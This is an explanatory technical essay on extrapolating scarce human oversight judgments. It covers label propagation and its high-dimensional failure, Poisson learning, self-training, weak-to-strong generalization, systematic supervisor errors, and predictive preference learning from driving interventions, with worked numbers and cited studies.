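Human interventions easily violate this condition. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 recorded states that look alike to the system, and the supervisor would veto the action in 50 of them because of something the recordings don't capture. She intervenes in all 50 but explicitly approves only 2% of the other 950. The cluster then has 50 vetoes and 19 approvals, so a majority vote vetoes an action that she would accept 95% of the time. If her silence counts as approval, the majority vote instead approves the action everywhere in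 the cluster, including in the 50 dangerous states. Adding more unjudged recordings solves neither problem, because they only describe the cluster more precisely.

Even a fair sample can give unstable results when it is small. In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a safety classifier learned from a limited number of labelled trajectories and then selected unlabelled ones for an agent to imitate. With 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels, the resulting agents were safe on 11, 12, 11 and 13 of 15 tasks. This is a good result for so few labels, but eight times as many labels made only two more tasks safe. Which tasks were safe also depended on which trajectories had labels, and a developer with only one set of labels couldn't tell which tasks had failed.

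The paper's main method learns to rank trajectories from comparisons between them and keeps all the safe-or-unsafe labels for checking the result, so it doesn't use the same labels for training and testing. Deliberately reversing some of the comparisons made the ranking worse, but the safety certificate remained valid.

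## Why does label propagation fail when labels are few?

In the chain of six states, two human labels were enough because a chain has only one dimension. A random walker can't pass a labelled state without landing on it, so it soon reaches a label. With more dimensions, the walker can go around labelled states. If a graph has a million states and ten labels, the walker may wander for so long that the label it reaches doesn't depend on where it started.

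*Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian* (Nadler, Srebro and Zhou, 2009) analyses what happens when the labels stay fixed and the number of unlabelled states grows without limit, while edges join states over ever shorter distances. In two or more dimensions, the solution becomes almost constant except for a narrow spike at each judged state, where it matches the human's label. This happens even if every label is correct and the graph describes similarity perfectly. This is a problem for oversight, where judgments are scarce and recordings are plentiful.

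### What a spike costs

Label propagation chooses the values that minimise the squared differences across edges. With very many states and short edges, this penalty approaches, up to a constant factor,

J(f) = ∫ ‖∇f(x)‖² ρ(x)² dx

where ∇f is the slope of the values and ρ(x) is the density of states at x. Suppose the states fill a cube with sides of length 1 evenly, so ρ = 1. Values that rise steadily from 0 on one face to 1 on the opposite face have a slope of 1 everywhere and cost 1, in any number of dimensions.

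Now suppose the value is 1 almost everywhere but drops to 0 at a single vetoed state, within a radius r. The squared slope inside the spike is 1/r², and the spike fills a ball of volume V_d · r^d, where d is the number of dimensions and V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The spike therefore costs

(1/r²) · V_d · r^d = V_d · r^(d−2)

| Dimensions | Cost at radius 0.1 | Cost at radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
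| 1 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In one dimension, a narrow spike has a high penalty, so label propagation produces gradual change. In three or more dimensions, the penalty falls towards zero as the spike narrows. In two dimensions, the borderline case, a cone-shaped spike has the same penalty at any width, but Nadler and colleagues construct a spike with a logarithmic profile whose penalty falls slowly to zero. Narrowing it from a radius of about 0.1 to 0.001 lowers their bound on the penalty from 2.7 to 0.9.

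Allowing the values to differ from the human labels at a penalty doesn't help, because the spikes already match the labels exactly. Keeping the edges at a fixed length is worse, because the method then degenerates even in one dimension.

In a simulation, Nadler and colleagues drew 3,000 points from two round groups in a plane, then labelled two points in one group −1 and two in the other +1. Label propagation gave nearly all the points values very close to zero. A cut-off at zero mislabelled 45% of the points, although a better-placed cut-off gave sensible results. An iterative solver stopped before it converged mislabelled only 17%. The values were so similar that small numerical errors could change a point's label.

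### How many labels are enough?

Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe (2020), in *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates*, let the number of labels grow with the number of states. The result depends on the labelling rate β, the share of states that have labels, and the graph's length scale ε, roughly the distance over which edges join states. Label propagation has a sensible limit when β is much larger than ε², but its values become constant when β is much smaller than ε².

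The random walker moves about ε per step and needs about 1/β steps to find a label. A random walk of k steps typically ends only about √k step lengths from its start, so the walker finds a label about ε/√β from where it started. If the whole space has a width of 1, this distance must be well below 1 for the label to be local, which means β must be well above ε².

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the overseer has judged 100 of a million states. Then β is 0.0001 and ε/√β is 5, so the walker has time to cross the whole space many times. The threshold is β = 0.0025, or 2,500 labels, and the overseer would need well over that many.

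A developer could use shorter edges, but if ε falls below roughly (ln n / n)^(1/d), where n is the number of states, the graph breaks into pieces. At that shortest usable length, the threshold is at about these numbers of labels:

| Dimensions | 1 million states | 100 million states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 18 |
| 3 | 580 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 3,700 | 43,000 |
| 10 | 107,000 | 4.5 million |

More recordings therefore increase the number of judgments the method needs. The figures leave out constants and are optimistic. The proof that the method works requires longer edges, which raises the 580 in the table to about 11,000. Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe conjecture that the longer edges aren't necessary.

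On MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, going from one to two labels per digit reduced label propagation's error by only about a tenth. Between four and 16 labels per digit, each doubling roughly halved the error.

### Poisson learning

Calder, Cook and colleagues (2020), in *Poisson Learning*, examined what the nearly constant solution still contains. Once a walker has forgotten where it started, its chance of ending at a particular judged state depends only on how well connected that state is. Every unjudged state then gets a value of about

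f ≈ Σⱼ Dⱼ yⱼ / Σⱼ Dⱼ

where the sums run over the judged states, yⱼ is the human's label and Dⱼ is the state's total edge weight. On MNIST, the algorithm computes a separate value for each digit and picks the largest. With one label per digit, the digit whose labelled image happens to be best connected wins almost everywhere, and accuracy was 16%, not far above the 10% from guessing. When the researchers subtracted the constant before picking the largest value, accuracy rose to 85.9%. The spikes' faint tails had held most of the information all along.

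Poisson learning builds this correction into the method. It doesn't fix the values at judged states. It treats each label as a source or a sink and solves

Σⱼ w_ij (f_i − f_j) = y_i − ȳ if a human judged state i, and 0 otherwise

where ȳ is the average label. A further condition sets the weighted average of all the values to zero. With nine approvals (1) and one veto (0), ȳ is 0.9, so each approval is a source of strength 0.1 and the veto is a sink of strength 0.9. In terms of random walks, walkers now start at the judged states, and the algorithm records which labels reach each state. Subtracting ȳ cancels the visits that walkers make after they have forgotten their starting points.

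The researchers compared methods on MNIST, on images of clothing (FashionMNIST) and on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each dataset has ten classes, and the results average 100 random choices of labelled images. Accuracy with one label per class was:

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label propagation | 16.1% | 18.4% | 10.4% |
| Nearest labelled image in the graph | 55.8% | 44.5% | 31.4% |
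| Poisson learning | 90.2% | 60.8% | 40.7% |

The advantage shrinks as labels accumulate. On MNIST, ordinary label propagation reached 69.5% with five labels per digit and about 95% with 16.

### Does Poisson learning recover lost information?

Nguyen (2022), in *Semi-supervised Learning on Large Graphs*, argues that Poisson learning still loses information on large graphs. In Nguyen's analysis, Poisson learning is equivalent to a standard variant of label propagation with a particular cut-off. Both methods rank the states in the same order, so Poisson learning can't improve the AUC, the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one.

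The point about the cut-off fits the jump from 16% to 85.9%, which also came from a shift. A good cut-off helps a lot if the ranking is sound, but the ranking may not stay sound as the graph grows. Bungert, Calder and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence rates for Poisson learning to a Poisson equation with measure data*, prove that with a fixed number of labels and ever more unlabelled states, Poisson learning approaches a definite function that isn't constant. This answers part of Nguyen's objection. But the guaranteed convergence is very slow. Halving the error bound requires edges about 32 times shorter in three dimensions and about 4,000 times shorter in ten. The proof also shows only that Poisson learning approaches its own limit, which may differ from the human's rule.

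Other repairs increase the penalty on spikes. If the penalty raises differences to a power p instead of squaring them, a spike of width r adds about r^(d−p), which becomes large for narrow spikes once p exceeds d. Livne (2026) made this practical on large graphs in *A Near-Linear-Time Solver for Graph p-Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning*, and reports 64% accuracy on MNIST for p = 3, against 36% for squared differences, with one label per digit. With ten features, though, p should in theory be above 10. Taking p to infinity limits the slope in any dimension, but Bungert and colleagues note that the result then ignores where states are common, which the cluster assumption relies on. They also describe methods that strengthen the edges near judged states.

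*Consistent Semi-Supervised Graph Regularization for High Dimensional Data* (2020) found that extra unlabelled data barely helped the ordinary method in high dimensions. In its simulations, centring the similarities between states fixed this. But a related centred method scored only 19.1% on MNIST in the comparison by Calder, Cook and colleagues.

Label propagation fails less badly when the states are described better. *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (David and Weinshall, 2026) tested several methods on the same image embeddings, with one label for each of 100 classes of photographs. With embeddings trained on the dataset itself, label propagation scored 29.4%, copying the nearest label 31.0% and Poisson learning 38.6%. With embeddings from DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million other images, the scores were 57.1%, 58.4% and 69.8%. The paper's own method did slightly better than Poisson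 learning in both cases. Even with the better embeddings, label propagation did no better than copying the nearest label.

The choice of method also matters more on some datasets than on others. *Graph-based Semi-Supervised Learning via Maximum Discrimination* (2026) reports some tests in which label propagation scored about 0.50 and Poisson learning over 0.70, and others in which the two scored about the same.

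### When most labels are approvals

David and Weinshall gave every class the same number of labels, but an overseer's labels are rarely that balanced. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. None of the label propagation research above concerns oversight, so applying it to oversight is an inference.

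If 97% of the labels are approvals and the judged states are about equally well connected, the nearly constant value is 0.97. With the usual cut-off of ½, the algorithm then approves everything except the vetoed states and perhaps their closest neighbours. A developer could easily miss this, because approving everything agrees with 97% of the human judgments. The developer could also mistake 0.97 for a measure of confidence, when it is only the share of approvals among the labels.

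If the developer records mainly interventions, the algorithm errs in the opposite direction. With 50 vetoes and 19 approvals, the earlier cluster would have a constant value of about 0.28, and the algorithm would veto everything.

Poisson learning avoids the shift, but it effectively compares a state's average closeness to the approvals with its average closeness to the vetoes, so one veto counts as much as nine approvals together. This is cautious, but it may block many acceptable actions if unsafe states are rare. The correction for class sizes that Calder, Cook and colleagues propose has no effect when the only classes are "approve" and "veto". Each state's "veto" score is the negative of its "approve" score, so multiplying each by a positive weight never changes which is larger. The developer would have to move the cut-off instead. If all the labels are approvals, every source has strength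 zero and every state gets the value 0. This makes the lack of information obvious, whereas ordinary label propagation would give every state a 1.

A developer can check for this failure by computing the weighted average of the labels and counting how many unjudged states have almost exactly that value. Another sign is a value that jumps from 0 at a vetoed state to 0.95 at its nearest neighbour. Scores that barely vary between judged states don't prove the failure, though, since nearly all the states might really be safe.

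A better test is to hide one veto and one approval together, run the algorithm on the remaining labels, and check which of the two hidden states gets the lower value. If they were hidden in separate runs, with 97 approvals and three vetoes, hiding the veto would raise the constant to 0.98 and hiding the approval would leave it at about 0.97, so the vetoed state would look safer. If the hidden veto scores lower in only about half of the pairs, the ranking is useless and no cut-off will help. If it nearly always scores lower, a shifted cut-off or Poisson learning can use the ranking. But with only three vetoes, each paired with a different approval, a useless ranking would still score the veto lower in all three pairs one time in eight.

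## Can a model trained on extrapolated labels correct their errors?

Label propagation covers only recorded states, but developers can use its labels to train a model that also covers new ones. A pseudolabel is a label produced by a model and then used as training data. Some pseudolabels are wrong, but the trained model often learns only some of the errors and ends up more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

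The simplest method of this kind is self-training, which has four steps:

1. Train a model on the human labels.
2. Let the model label the unjudged states.
3. Keep the labels in which the model is most confident.
4. Train the model again on the human labels and the kept ones, then return to step 2.

Humans judge states only in the first step, so any improvement must come from how the unjudged states are arranged and what the model learns easily.

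### How correct labels can outvote wrong ones

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, explain when this works. In their analysis, a student model learns from pseudolabels and also pays a penalty whenever it gives different labels to a state and to a slightly altered copy, such as a brighter version of the same image. Two states are neighbours if their altered copies overlap. The expansion assumption is that within each class (all the states that deserve the same label), any small set V has a neighbourhood at least c times as large:

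P(neighbourhood of V) ≥ c · P(V)

Here P is a share of the class. Suppose that 10% of the states that deserve a veto have wrong pseudolabels, and that c is 3. The neighbourhood of the wrong region then covers at least 30% of the class, including the mislabelled 10%, so at least 20% of the class consists of correctly labelled neighbours. A student that treats neighbours alike can't copy the errors without getting these neighbours wrong too, and so disagreeing with its training labels on at least 20% of the class. Correcting every error fits the flawed labels better, because the student then disagrees with them on only 10%.

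But the student could also copy half of the errors, which make up 5% of the class. Their neighbourhood covers at least 15%, but 10% of that may be the wrong region itself, which leaves only 5% that pulls the other way. The student would correct 5% of the class and spoil another 5%. It would disagree with its training labels on 10%, as the true rule does, and make as many mistakes as the pseudolabels. This is why a c of 3 isn't enough to guarantee an improvement. Wei and colleagues prove that, for c above 3,

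student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · (pseudolabel error) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

If c is 5, the first term is half the pseudolabel error. In the second term, μ is the share of states that have an altered copy with a different true label. If μ is 1%, this term adds 2.5 percentage points, so the choice of alterations matters. Cropping, for example, could remove the child behind the parked car, and training would then push the student to give both frames the same label.

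If a wrongly labelled region is isolated, it has no correctly labelled neighbours to counteract its errors. Suppose the model has wrongly approved every recording from snowy nights, and no other recordings resemble them. The region's neighbourhood is then the region itself, so c is 1. The student can copy every error while matching its training labels perfectly and giving neighbouring recordings the same label.

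A developer can't check for islands from the recordings alone, because expansion concerns all the states that could occur. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with an image generator. They searched the generator's possible outputs and found correctly classified neighbours for images that a classifier got wrong. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. A neural network can benefit from neighbours that are missing from its training set, whereas label propagation needs them in its graph.

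### Learning from a weaker teacher

Unlike self-training, where a model learns from its own labels, weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a more capable student learns from a weaker teacher and surpasses it. Burns and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, using this setup as a model of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), their main result was that a GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two.

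Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, distinguish pseudolabel correction, where the student is right on some cases that the teacher labelled wrongly, from coverage expansion, where the student does well on cases that the teacher didn't label. Their test used film reviews and a crude teacher, which labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label.

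For correction, the correctly labelled reviews must have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones, where neighbours are paraphrases of each other. Let α be the teacher's error rate, d the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher, and c a measure of how well the two groups connect. If the student always treats neighbours alike, then

student's error ≤ d + α · (1 − 3c/2)

This is below α only if d is less than 1.5 · c · α. On negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and c was 0.85, so the limit for d was 14%. The student disagreed with the teacher on 12% of these reviews, and its error was 4%. On positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and c was 0.50, so the limit was 25%. The student disagreed on 29% of them, and its error was 35%, slightly higher than the teacher's.

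Coverage expansion requires the unlabelled cases to have neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones. In the ideal case, a student that is wrong on a share e of the unlabelled cases is also wrong on at least a share e of the correctly labelled ones, and right on at least a share 1 − e of the wrongly labelled ones. It disagrees with the teacher on both groups, so

d ≥ (1 − α) · e + α · (1 − e), and therefore e ≤ (d − α) / (1 − 2α)

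By the theorem, if the teacher is wrong on 10% of cases and the student disagrees with it on 18%, the student is wrong on at most 10% of the cases that the teacher never labelled. In the film-review test, the student was wrong on 16% of the unlabelled negative reviews and 29% of the unlabelled positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A supervisor who judges only some situations similarly leaves the student to label the rest. But the theorem gives no bound on the student's error if the unjudged situations have no neighbours among the judged ones, as might be true of a skid.

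The result also depends on the student. A student that only counts words could give "incredible" a positive weight, "horrible" a negative weight and every other word zero. It would then copy the teacher exactly and learn nothing about the remaining reviews. The student in the test used sentence embeddings from a pretrained network and couldn't reproduce the teacher's labels exactly from them. Lang and colleagues conclude that a student improves on its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors.

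They also show that a developer can estimate c from a finite sample. Finding the worst-connected set exactly is intractable, so they use an approximation. The estimate requires knowing which of the teacher's labels are wrong, so someone has to supply true labels for the sample.

### When easy and hard patterns occur together

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* that the cases that teach a student something its teacher doesn't know are those that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher can use, and a hard one, which only the student can detect.

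Suppose a supervisor vetoes overtaking whenever the lorry ahead shows its brake lights. The car's sensors also detect a slight sway, invisible to her, that often comes before a lorry brakes. If many recordings contain both the sway and the brake lights, the student can learn from her vetoes that the sway is a warning, and then recognise the danger behind a lorry with broken brake lights. If the sway and the brake lights never appear together, every recording of the sway is labelled as approved, and the student learns that the sway is harmless.

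Shin and colleagues tested this on 19 language datasets, with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. The student generally improved as the proportion of overlapping cases rose. With enough of them, it came close to a model trained on true labels, but with too few it did worse than its teacher. The researchers had to estimate which cases overlapped, partly from the teacher's confidence, and they had little training data when few cases did. Some of the poor results may therefore reflect estimation errors or small training sets. In a simulation where they controlled the patterns, the gains were mainly on cases with only the hard pattern.

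### Self-training on preferences

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, applied the four-step loop to reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train language models. The researchers started with about 700,000 labelled comparisons from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. In each round, the model labelled the remaining comparisons, and the researchers kept only the labels to which it gave a probability of at least 0.8. They note that without such a filter, the model would only learn to repeat its own predictions.

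They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 comparisons:

| Model | Share of labels used | Before self-training | After three rounds | With all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 1/16 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 1/4 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |

Self-training closed 88% of the gap to full labelling for the larger model and 76% for the smaller one. A third model, PairRM, already trained to predict preferences, received no further human labels. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, mostly because its score on safety questions more than doubled.

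These averages include a loss on difficult chat questions, where PairRM's accuracy fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is worse than guessing. Gemma-2B scored 50.0% on these questions before any preference training, fell to 36.0% after training on the human-labelled quarter, and stayed at about that level through self-training. He et al. attribute Gemma's drop to answer length, since the ordinary chat questions tend to favour long answers and the difficult ones short answers. Gemma still scored only 37.5% when trained on all the original labels, so those labels probably contributed more to the drop than self-training did.

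### Errors that pass the confidence threshold

He et al. acknowledge that a poor initial model may produce poor pseudolabels and spread its errors through later rounds. In this problem, often called confirmation bias, the model trains on its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them. They argue that the threshold substantially reduces the problem, and Gemma-2B's stated probabilities did become more accurate during self-training.

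A confidence threshold removes low-confidence errors but keeps high-confidence ones. Even if the model's probabilities are accurate on average, a threshold of 0.8 allows up to 20% of the accepted labels to be wrong. Those errors may also be concentrated in one kind of situation, such as snowy nights, where every accepted label could be wrong.

The threshold can also change the balance between approvals and vetoes. Suppose 500 of 10,000 unjudged states should be vetoed. A model trained on few vetoes might confidently approve 9,200 states, 200 of them wrongly, and confidently veto only 100. Vetoes then make up 1.1% of the accepted labels, although 5% of the states should be vetoed. The next model trained on these labels underestimates how common vetoes should be, and is likely to be even less confident in them. A developer can correct the balance if she knows the true share of vetoes, but she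 can't determine that share from the model's own labels.

### What a capable student recovers in 2026

Researchers usually report weak-to-strong results as the performance gap recovered. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as the same model would if trained on true labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, with two small open models as teacher and student, and the best score was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 0.97 in five days.

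Several of the agents' methods use ideas from the theory. One, which scored 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the student's own representation, for example because nearby examples have the same label. Another, which scored 0.78, estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of examples. It combines these error rates with the student's first guess to correct the labels, trains the student on the corrected labels, and repeats.

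According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it improved the result by half a percentage point, within the noise. The model's first guesses were too weak to correct many labels, although the researchers suspect a better way of asking for them would help.

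The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see a score based on the true answers, an advantage an overseer would lack. The student never trained on those answers, but the scores guided the choice of method. A developer can't choose between methods this way if nobody can judge the cases in question.

A large difference in ability between teacher and student may also reduce the benefit. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the two models were closer in size. This is discouraging for human oversight if AI systems keep moving further ahead of their supervisors.

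*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that, in a simple kind of neural network, the error of a student trained on a teacher's labels can shrink in proportion to the square of the teacher's error. Reducing the teacher's error tenfold would then reduce the student's a hundredfold. The paper also identifies conditions under which the student improves less or not at all.

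### From easy cases to hard ones

An overseer who would label hard cases badly could label only the easy ones and hope that the model generalizes to the hard ones. Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Hase and colleagues reported that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They used the results of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty. They then divided each dataset into ten levels and trained models on one level at a time. The models improved less the further a level's difficulty was from that of the training level, and when the difference was large, they sometimes did worse than before training.

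Difficulty for models had little to do with most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. This complicates the lesson for oversight, because an overseer labels the cases she finds easy, and many of these could be hard for the model. Her labels may therefore cover a wider range of model difficulty than a single level in this experiment. Kordi and colleagues suggest that mixing difficulty levels in this way explains some of the earlier, more favourable results. But all their questions had known answers, so the experiment can't show what happens on cases that people can't judge.

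A model trained on easy cases can also learn to track something other than correctness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use labels only on easy cases or no labels at all. For the easy-to-hard method, they trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations, using statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to harder questions. When they added a remark that some character agreed with a particular solution to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

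Another test, which resembles oversight more closely, required the methods to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or all of the unlabelled training examples were safe, the methods that used those examples ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one at most 75% of the time. The easy-to-hard classifier, which didn't use them, did so 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter one.

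The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on maths problems. A confidence threshold would therefore have let many of these labels through. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong methods or retrain the language models themselves, so those approaches might do better.

### Errors that the overseer makes every time

Most mechanisms that correct label errors rely on those errors being hard to learn. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists reasons a student may fail to copy its teacher's errors: it represents the data differently, its training favours simpler rules, its training stops early, or it sees too few examples. But a capable student can learn systematic human errors, because they follow a pattern.

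Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a student that learns linearly inherits in full any error it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest error. A more capable student can come closer to the true rule, but it can also reproduce more of the supervisors' mistakes.

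Using several supervisors helps only if their errors differ. Suppose they all underestimate stopping distances on wet roads by 10 metres. Their labels agree, and perfect supervisors would give the same labels if cars stopped 10 metres sooner on those roads. We cannot tell these two possibilities apart by adding any amount of unlabelled driving data. Li and Cai construct a case in which the same data fit two possible true rules. A model trained on one supervisor's labels is more accurate than that supervisor under one rule and less accurate under the other. Without any true labels, no method can be right more than half the time under both rules.

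People can be consistently wrong in practice too. In an experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five people guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. They agreed with one another perfectly but were right on only 60% of the test examples. A language model trained on their labels performed worse than it was capable of. Training without human labels doesn't always work either. The same paper invented an overseer who prefers poems that mention the sun, and its method, which uses no human labels, predicted her preferences no better than chance.

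A small number of reliable labels helps a model correct errors in extrapolated labels. Li and Cai show that the number needed to choose the best weighting of several supervisors depends on how many differences between them remain unresolved, not on how complex the student's representation is. With five supervisors, there are at most four such differences. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody can measure generalization directly on a task whose results nobody can evaluate. A developer can get reliable labels for stopping distances from a test track or from recordings of where cars actually stopped, but there may be no equivalent source for a long research report whose mistakes no reader can find.

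## Can one human intervention be applied to the states predicted to follow it?

The methods described so far extrapolate between states that resemble one another. States are also linked in time, because each action leads to the next state. If a supervisor takes the wheel because the car is heading for a parked lorry, she would presumably object to the same course a few tenths of a second later, when the lorry is closer. A developer could therefore also apply her correction to the states the car would have reached if she hadn't intervened. This is attractive because a supervisor who intervenes early never demonstrates what to do in the most dangerous states.

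### Predict, intervene, record

Predictive Preference Learning, the method that Cai and colleagues tested on simulated cars, repeats a short cycle in which each step lasts a tenth of a second:

1. The car's policy proposes an action, and the model predicts the next ten states if the car keeps repeating it.
2. After seeing the predicted path, the supervisor either lets the car drive for the next ten steps or takes over for all of them.
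3. While she drives, the algorithm records each of her actions together with the state in which she took it. At every step, it also computes what the car would have done and predicts the next L states under that action.
4. For the present state and each of the L predicted ones, the algorithm records that her action is preferable to the car's.

The number L is the preference horizon. If L is 4, a ten-step takeover produces ten real demonstrations and 50 comparisons, 40 of which concern states that were only predicted.

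Training then combines two losses. One rewards the policy for repeating the human's actions in the states where she took them. The other applies to each comparison:

−log σ( β · [log π(a_h | s) − log π(a_n | s)] )

Here a_h is the human's action, a_n is the action the car proposed, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that Cai and colleagues set to 0.1. The loss falls as the policy makes a_h more probable relative to a_n, whether or not a_h is the best action available.

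### Why the horizon has a best length

Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the trained agent can perform than the human. If J is the expected total reward, then

J(human) − J(agent) = O( √(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist )

The term ε measures how imperfectly training fitted the comparisons. The label error, δ_pref, measures how much the recorded pairs of actions differ from those the human and the agent would have chosen in the same states. The mismatch, δ_dist, measures how much the labelled states differ from the states the agent visits. Both δ_pref and δ_dist lie between 0 and 1.

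Suppose a car that nobody corrects would pass through ten equally frequent states as it approaches the lorry, and would drive straight on in all of them. The supervisor takes over in the first state and steers gently to the left. She would do the same in the next four states, but in the last five she would brake hard. With a horizon of L, the labels cover the first L + 1 states. The mismatch is then the share of the ten states without a label, and the label error is the share of labels that are wrong. If training is perfect and all the constants are 1, the bound takes these values:

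| L | Mismatch | Label error | √(label error) + mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The total falls until L reaches 4 and then jumps. Because of the square root, even a small label error increases the total a lot. Going from 4 to 5 reduces the mismatch by 0.1 but adds 0.41 for the wrong label.

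The horizon L doesn't appear in the theorem itself. Cai and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that a longer horizon lowers the mismatch and raises the label error. The label error might not rise on a long straight road, where the same correction could stay right for several seconds. The mismatch might not fall, because the predicted states assume that the car repeats one action, whereas its policy would normally choose a new one at each step. Some of the labels may therefore concern states that the car would never visit. The states it visits also change as it learns. A proof would need a limit on how quickly the supervisor's preferred action changes along the path, like the Lipschitz constant in the lawn example.

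The full bound also has constants that matter:

J(human) − J(agent) ≤ U/(1 − γ) · ( √( [ε + 4(βM + log 2) · δ_pref] / (2β) + βM²/8 ) + 2δ_dist )

U is the most that one choice of action can change the long-run reward, γ is the discount factor, and M is the largest difference between the log-probabilities of two actions in the same state. The term βM²/8 remains even if the labels, training and coverage are perfect. Suppose the supervisor is up to 150 times as likely to choose one action as another, so M is about 5. If β is 0.1, the square root is at least 0.56, but the disagreement between two policies that it stands for can never exceed 1. A smaller β reduces this term but magnifies the label error.

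The bound's measure of difference also treats steering angles of 5.0 and 5.1 degrees as entirely different actions. For continuous controls, the bound therefore shows which errors matter but can't predict how well the agent will perform.

### Results with human supervisors

Five university students with driving licences trained simulated cars in heavy traffic. After 10,000 steps, cars trained with Predictive Preference Learning reached their destination in 76% of test drives, compared with 95% for a human driver. The best competing method, Proxy Value Propagation, reached 46%. Peng, Mo and colleagues introduced it in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2023). The new method also needed 2,900 steps of human driving instead of 4,900, and a training run took 12 minutes.

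The predicted path on the screen can't explain the whole advantage. In another test, a trained neural network replaced the human and applied the same takeover rule for every method. Predictive Preference Learning reached 80% after 6,000 steps, while Proxy Value Propagation reached 56% after 10,000.

The best horizon for driving was 4, or 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels less than 6 metres. The exact value wasn't critical, since any horizon from 3 to 5 gave better results after 10,000 steps than Proxy Value Propagation did after 15,000. Longer horizons eventually did worse. Cai and colleagues used a horizon of 6 for a robot arm that fits a metal ring over a cylinder, so a developer would have to tune the horizon again for each task.

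The method tolerated fairly large prediction errors. With random noise of up to 25% of the size of the predicted state, it still beat all the competing methods at driving and at wiping a whiteboard. For the metal ring, the limit was 12.5%. Systematic errors may not average out as random noise partly does, but one such error did little harm. A simple physics model that assumes all other vehicles stand still gave 78% success, compared with 81% for the full simulator. All these experiments were simulated, though, and Cai and colleagues assume that the human always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately.

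### A comparison outlasts a command

Cai and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which of them mattered. These tests used the neural network as the supervisor and 10,000 steps of training:

| What the car learned from | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's actions, copied as targets into the predicted states | 36% |
| The supervisor's demonstrations only, without extrapolation | 42% |
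| Demonstrations and comparisons, with a random action in place of the car's | 38% |
| Demonstrations and comparisons, with a random action in place of the supervisor's | 45% |
| Comparisons only | 4% |
| Demonstrations and comparisons | 81% |

Copying the correction into the predicted states as a target was worse than not extrapolating at all. A likely reason is that a target has to be the right action, whereas a comparison only has to identify the better of two actions, so it stays correct in more of the predicted states. Suppose the supervisor steers 5 degrees to the left, and two steps later the right angle would be 8 degrees. Using her action as a target there would teach the car to turn too little, but the comparison would still be correct because 5 degrees to the left is better than driving straight at the lorry.

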